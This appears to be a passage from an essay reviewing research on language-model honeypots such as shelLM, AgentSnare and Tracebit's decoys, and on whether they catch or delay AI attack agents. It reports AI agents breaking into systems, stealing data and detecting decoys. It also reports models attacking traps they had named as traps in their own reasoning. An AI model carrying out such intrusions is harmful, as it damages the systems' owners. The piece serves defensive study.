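The researchers report that shelLM answered 98.9% of 276 commands correctly. The four groups add up to 283 commands, so the reported total seems to leave out the one human's session. Including it lowers the rate only slightly, to 98.6% (279 of 283), but it is the only session that bears on whether shelLM can deceive people.

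The 276 automated commands are also repetitive. In 46 sessions the Oracle program tried to change a password, and in 83 another program uploaded a file, each disconnecting right afterward. The 21 Mirai sessions average exactly seven commands each, as they would if the same script ran every time. If so, the headline percentage is based on about nine different actions.

The result is still reassuring for a decoy that has to run unattended. Automated attacks send batches of commands that no ordinary user would type, and a language model could easily have replied with an explanation or an apology. Sladić and colleagues found obvious mistakes or broken output in only three of the 276 replies, and three sessions in which the model added unnecessary text at the end.

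A bot that runs a fixed script has no beliefs about the machine. It may check a reply for a particular word, or ignore the replies and send the next command. The Mirai variant was written to download and run a program. shelLM could print text suggesting that this had worked, and the researchers could count the reply as correct, even though the botnet had not gained a machine.

Longer sessions do not prove that attackers believed the decoy either. In a three-week trial by Guan and others, which Bridges and colleagues describe, visitors that did more than scan typed an average of 2.96 commands into Cowrie and 5.83 into the best language-model honeypot. But a script that stops at the first failed command will run longer on a decoy that answers every command. Such trials can show that a language-model honeypot records more of an attack than Cowrie does, which is useful. The shelLM deployment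 cannot show this because it had no Cowrie servers beside it for comparison.

The only human typed seven commands, including `ifconfig`, `top`, `history` and `ps`, apparently to look the system over. shelLM answered one of them incorrectly. Sladić and colleagues present the visit as a sign that shelLM engaged a human attacker, but seven commands are just as consistent with someone who took a quick look, saw the mistake and left.

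## Why does Garcia want AI on the defender's side, and does the case hold against AI attackers?

Stratosphere Lab gave its reasons for building generative honeypots on its project page. The page probably dates from 2023, because the newest publication it lists is a conference poster on shelLM from that year. In the summer of 2026, while he and Sladić were promoting a product, Garcia made the broader claim that defenders must use AI.

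On the project page, Stratosphere Lab writes that security workers had so far used language models mainly to summarize, explain and attack. The researchers thought the models could also be used for defense. With model-generated text, a honeypot could show intruders "complex and variable content", answer coherently and hold their attention for longer, which would give defenders more time to protect the network. The researchers qualify these claims with "if successful" and "if produced correctly", and they hardly mention attackers who use AI.

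In 2026, AI attackers are central to Garcia's case. CTU FEE, the university's electrical engineering faculty, quotes him and Sladić in an announcement. The news site Novinky.cz carried the same remarks on July 2, in an article reproduced by the Czech Technical University (2026). Sladić says today's security products are good at stopping attacks from outside, but an intruder who logs in with an employee's stolen password gets past them. Garcia wants organizations to control what such an intruder sees and believes. He says keeping an attacker busy in a controlled environment for "two or three hours" can make the difference between a successful defence and a major data breach. He argues that AI must become part of the defence because it is making attacks faster and more sophisticated, and human teams alone "can no longer react quickly enough".

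The product is Decor, a set of decoy services and systems designed to look like a company's own infrastructure. In July 2026 the team was finishing the simplest version worth showing to customers and discussing pilot installations, which it hoped would begin within months. Sladić says the technology works and that they have tested it in the laboratory and in "limited real-world environments", but the announcement gives no results. He says the biggest obstacle is gaining customers' trust. To reassure them, the team designed Decor so that the customer installs no extra hardware or software, according to an *MF Dnes* article reproduced by the Czech Technical University (2026). The article does not explain how the decoys then appear inside the customer's network.

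The remark about two or three hours may be true, but it is also a sales pitch, because Sladić and Garcia hope to sell Decor.

The argument has a gap, though, because the obvious remedy for slow human reactions is an automatic one. A rule could disable the accountant's password as soon as anyone uses it on backup-02, without any language model. The laboratory's other line of research, in which a model chooses a defensive agent's moves, follows more directly from Garcia's premise than shelLM does. A generative honeypot helps a slow human team only by delaying the intruder.

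### Stolen passwords and early warning

The start of the argument holds up well. TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* describes an intrusion on November 28, 2025, into an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The attacker found valid credentials in publicly readable storage and had full administrative control eight minutes later. Researchers at the security company Sysdig saw strong evidence that a language model had helped the attacker do reconnaissance, write code and make decisions. This is a single case, but it supports the worries about both passwords and speed.

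Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts, has tested whether decoys give early warning of attacks by AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and issues the commands on its own. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* reports 951 attacks by ten models on a controlled AWS environment. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs in which they gained those rights, they had already set off a decoy, a median of eight minutes before their first critical action.

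Tracebit's decoys were fixed items that no model wrote. An attacker only had to touch one to be detected, so the decoys didn't have to stay convincing for long. The result should carry over to shells to the extent that logging in to a decoy server is also contact. But it doesn't show how soon an agent would find one such server in a large company network, because Tracebit chose both the environment and where to put its decoys.

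In *Context bombs* (2026), Tracebit's co-founder Sam Cox calls eight minutes "an uncomfortably short window" in which to notice an attack, understand it and contain it. Garcia therefore seems right that a team working by hand will often be too late, even when the decoy works. Cox goes on to propose traps that make the agent stop.

### The laboratory's own attacker

Garcia's group has also built an attacking agent. *ARACNE* (Nieponice, Valeros and Garcia, February 2025) describes a program that connects to a computer over SSH and pursues a goal without human help. The researchers gave it ten goals on a test copy of shelLM, including copying a cryptocurrency wallet, stealing a customer database and finding out whether the system was a honeypot. The agent tried each goal twice, once with its full history available and once with a summary. Experts judged the outcomes by hand and found that it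 achieved six of the ten goals each time, but only four of them both times.

A 60% success rate for the attacker sounds bad for shelLM, but almost all of these successes cost the defender nothing. The customer database did not exist, and neither did the second computer that ARACNE "reached". The model had written text saying that the commands worked. In the configuration with summaries, ARACNE spent 29 actions on stealing the database. The paper scores this as a loss for shelLM, yet a defender could hardly ask for more, since the intruder has wasted its effort and shown what it came for. (Nieponice and colleagues also write that no attack succeeded after more than 20 actions, which overlooks this one.)

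Quick successes are less useful to the defender. With the full history, ARACNE averaged only 2.8 actions per achieved goal, and it copied the wallet in three. A real intruder who believes they have the wallet after three commands may move on to the next machine. A decoy meant to delay intruders has to make what they want hard to reach, as well as give realistic answers.

The defender does lose something when an attacker recognizes the decoy. With its full history, ARACNE correctly identified shelLM as a honeypot in two actions. With summaries, it also stopped after two actions but got the answer wrong. The login still alerts the defender, but an intruder who recognizes the decoy stops revealing their aims and goes back to the real machines, now knowing that the network contains traps.

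One correct verdict out of two is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen. The goal had already raised the possibility of a honeypot, and the researchers ran out of time for a planned test of whether ARACNE would call a real server a honeypot too. They also consider the sample too small to decide between the two configurations. ARACNE ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and attackers now have much better ones.

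### Newer agents and model-written decoys

*Honeyval*, from May 2026, has the control that ARACNE lacked. Its researchers, at ETH Zurich, Google and elsewhere, had five inexpensive language models imitate 16 small web applications. Four AI agents attacked the imitations, simple rule-based decoys, and real versions of the same applications. Every agent had a specific goal, such as deleting a database table, and was told that it might be facing a honeypot and could leave.

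The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-written decoys and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. On average, they identified 24% of the model-written decoys and most of the rule-based ones. One agent, Gemini CLI, identified more decoys than the others but flagged real applications about as often as decoys, so its verdicts were of little use. Running the decoy usually cost less than running the attacker.

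When agents did report a honeypot, they commonly cited inconsistencies, including replies that conflicted with earlier ones. They also repeatedly mentioned slow replies and timeouts, and even the fastest of the five models had a median response time of more than three seconds. shelLM has both faults. The 24% figure is harder to apply to shelLM, because each *Honeyval* decoy received the full written specification of a web application, which is short, whereas a model imitating a shell has to make up an entire computer. *Honeyval* leaves shells to future work.

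*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested decoy shells against AI agents. Four agents attacked 15 web applications with real vulnerabilities. The researchers advertised an SSH maintenance login next to each application. The login led to one of three decoys: Cowrie, HoneyLLMd (a language-model shell), or their own system, AgentSnare. They counted how many of an agent's actions went to the decoy and checked whether the agent still broke into the real application in any of three attempts.

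| Decoy behind the login | Actions spent on the decoy | Real applications exploited |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 0 of 60 |

This is the best available evidence that a language model makes a shell decoy more useful against AI attackers, but the advantage over Cowrie varied with the attacking model. HoneyLLMd absorbed 34.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's actions, compared with 13.8% for Cowrie. With GPT-5.4, both decoys absorbed about 20%.

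AgentSnare did better by changing the part of the design that causes problems in shelLM. Its model invents a file or password only when the agent first looks for it. The program then stores the new facts in a ledger, and ordinary code uses the ledger to answer later commands. Wang and colleagues measured the ledger's effect with another attacker, which broke into six of the 15 applications when there was no defence. It broke into four when a strong general model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote each reply from its prompt, and into one when the same model had the ledger. shelLM was not in the comparison, but it works like the version without the ledger, so a better model alone would probably not fix it.

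The experiment limited each agent to 200 actions, so every action on the decoy left fewer for the real target. This makes decoys look more effective than they would be against an attacker with the money to allow more actions.

The four agents had also received no warning about decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents recognized known honeypots 97% of the time when told what to look for, compared with 19% when not told. A decoy that generates new contents each time should have fewer known signs to look for. In a test by Wang and colleagues, AgentSnare still absorbed 39.6% of the actions of an attacker built to detect deception. That is encouraging for varied decoys, as long as attackers don't learn to recognize them by their slowness and contradictions.

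### Seeing the trap and attacking anyway

Garcia speaks of controlling what attackers believe, but AI agents can act in ways that don't match their beliefs. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) summarize their preprint *Honeyquest for LLMs*. They showed 21 language models 174 file listings, web logs and similar snapshots, and the models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. The researchers compared these answers with those of 47 people from an earlier study by another group.

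The models fell for 78.5% of the traps and the people for 37%. Even when a model had named a trap in its written reasoning, the model attacked that trap 73% of the time. Models that recognized more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, showed recognition in 98% of cases and still fell for 73% of the traps. Obvious bait, such as a file called `passwords.txt`, worked especially well.

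If this holds in real attacks, defenders have more reason to use decoys but less reason to make them convincing. A crude fake password would catch an AI intruder, and writing one would not take a language model. The models were also better than the people at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%). Traps had distracted people from those weaknesses but did not distract the models. Prinos and colleagues conclude that defenders should use decoys to detect AI attackers and not count on decoys to lead them away.

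They work for Horizon3.ai, a security company, and their test differs considerably from a real intrusion. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, notes that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory, and that the snapshots covered only reconnaissance. Marking a trap had no consequences, and a model could mark both the trap and the real weakness. In the AgentSnare experiment, acting on the decoy used up part of a fixed budget, which may be why decoys did draw those agents away. The result about obvious bait may also apply to a tempting file inside a shell, but it provides no evidence about how long an agent would stay in a shell that contradicts itself.

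Tracebit found that AI agents did less damage when their instructions mentioned possible deception, much as people in the Tularosa Study made less progress when warned of it. Cox points out that defenders can't use this directly, because they don't write the attacker's instructions.

### Is there evidence for two or three hours?

No published experiment shows a shell written by a language model holding an attacker, human or AI, for two or three hours. Neither Decor's announcement nor the papers on shelLM contain such a measurement. The 12 people in the first shelLM test, who had agreed to help with an experiment, stayed for 35 minutes on average.

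The studies of AI agents mostly measure something other than time. Wang and colleagues define "Delay" as the share of actions spent on the decoy. *Honeyval* counted requests and limited its runs to an hour or 50 steps. Its published averages suggest that an agent sending requests one at a time would spend roughly 4 minutes waiting for the decoy's replies with the fastest model and 16 with the slowest. The agent's own thinking would add to that, but the total would still be well under two hours.

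The closest measurement comes from Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a study of 773 attacks by seven models on an AWS environment. The company added nine kinds of trap designed to waste an agent's effort or steer it away from real targets. With all nine in place, attacks by OpenAI's Astra lasted 81 minutes on average instead of 9. The 81 minutes include time the agent spent after reaching an objective, so not all of it was delay. For another model, GLM 5.3, one trap that involved cracking encrypted files raised the time to the first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, though the agent still reached it in all ten runs.

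Delays of half an hour or more are therefore possible, at least in a vendor's test environment. Tracebit stopped every run after two hours, so it could not have observed a three-hour delay. Its traps were fixed and didn't depend on a language model's replies. They worked by giving the agent a laborious task. shelLM could perhaps do the same by making its invented wallet harder to open.

It is also much harder for a decoy to last two hours against an AI attacker. An agent that sends a command every 20 seconds would send 360 in that time, about 14 times as many as would fill the first shelLM's memory in the earlier example. Newer models can hold far more text, but the decoy would still have to keep 360 answers consistent.

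Even a perfect shell would occupy only the session inside it. A person generally works on one machine at a time, so two hours spent in a decoy keep them away from the real servers. An attacker with several agents can leave one in the decoy while the others carry on. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. It considers keeping them from their objective more valuable than wasting their resources. Garcia's two-hour figure is plausible for a human intruder who is fooled, but it applies to an AI attacker only if that attacker works alone and in sequence.

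### Using the model before the attack

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tried a defence that does not depend on keeping the attacker interested. Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's code and plans decoy pages and fake passwords. This took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application. During the attack, ordinary code detects any visitor that touches a decoy or sends a clearly hostile request to a part of the application the model marked as risky, and redirects all later requests from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application.

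Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. It broke into 20 of 40 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the decoys, its attack worked on the copy instead of the real application.

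Roh and colleagues also tried adding a live model that invented new decoys during the attack, along with stricter rules for spotting attackers. They found no significant difference against ARTEX. The live model started work only after the attacker had been moved to the copy, so this was not a fair test of what shelLM does. AI still clearly helped the defenders by planning in advance, while fixed code reacted quickly, which Garcia says human teams cannot do.

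The same arrangement should be possible for SSH, since Cowrie can already pass an intruder to a virtual machine. But the defender would have to maintain that machine and keep the intruder from escaping it, which is the work shelLM was meant to avoid.
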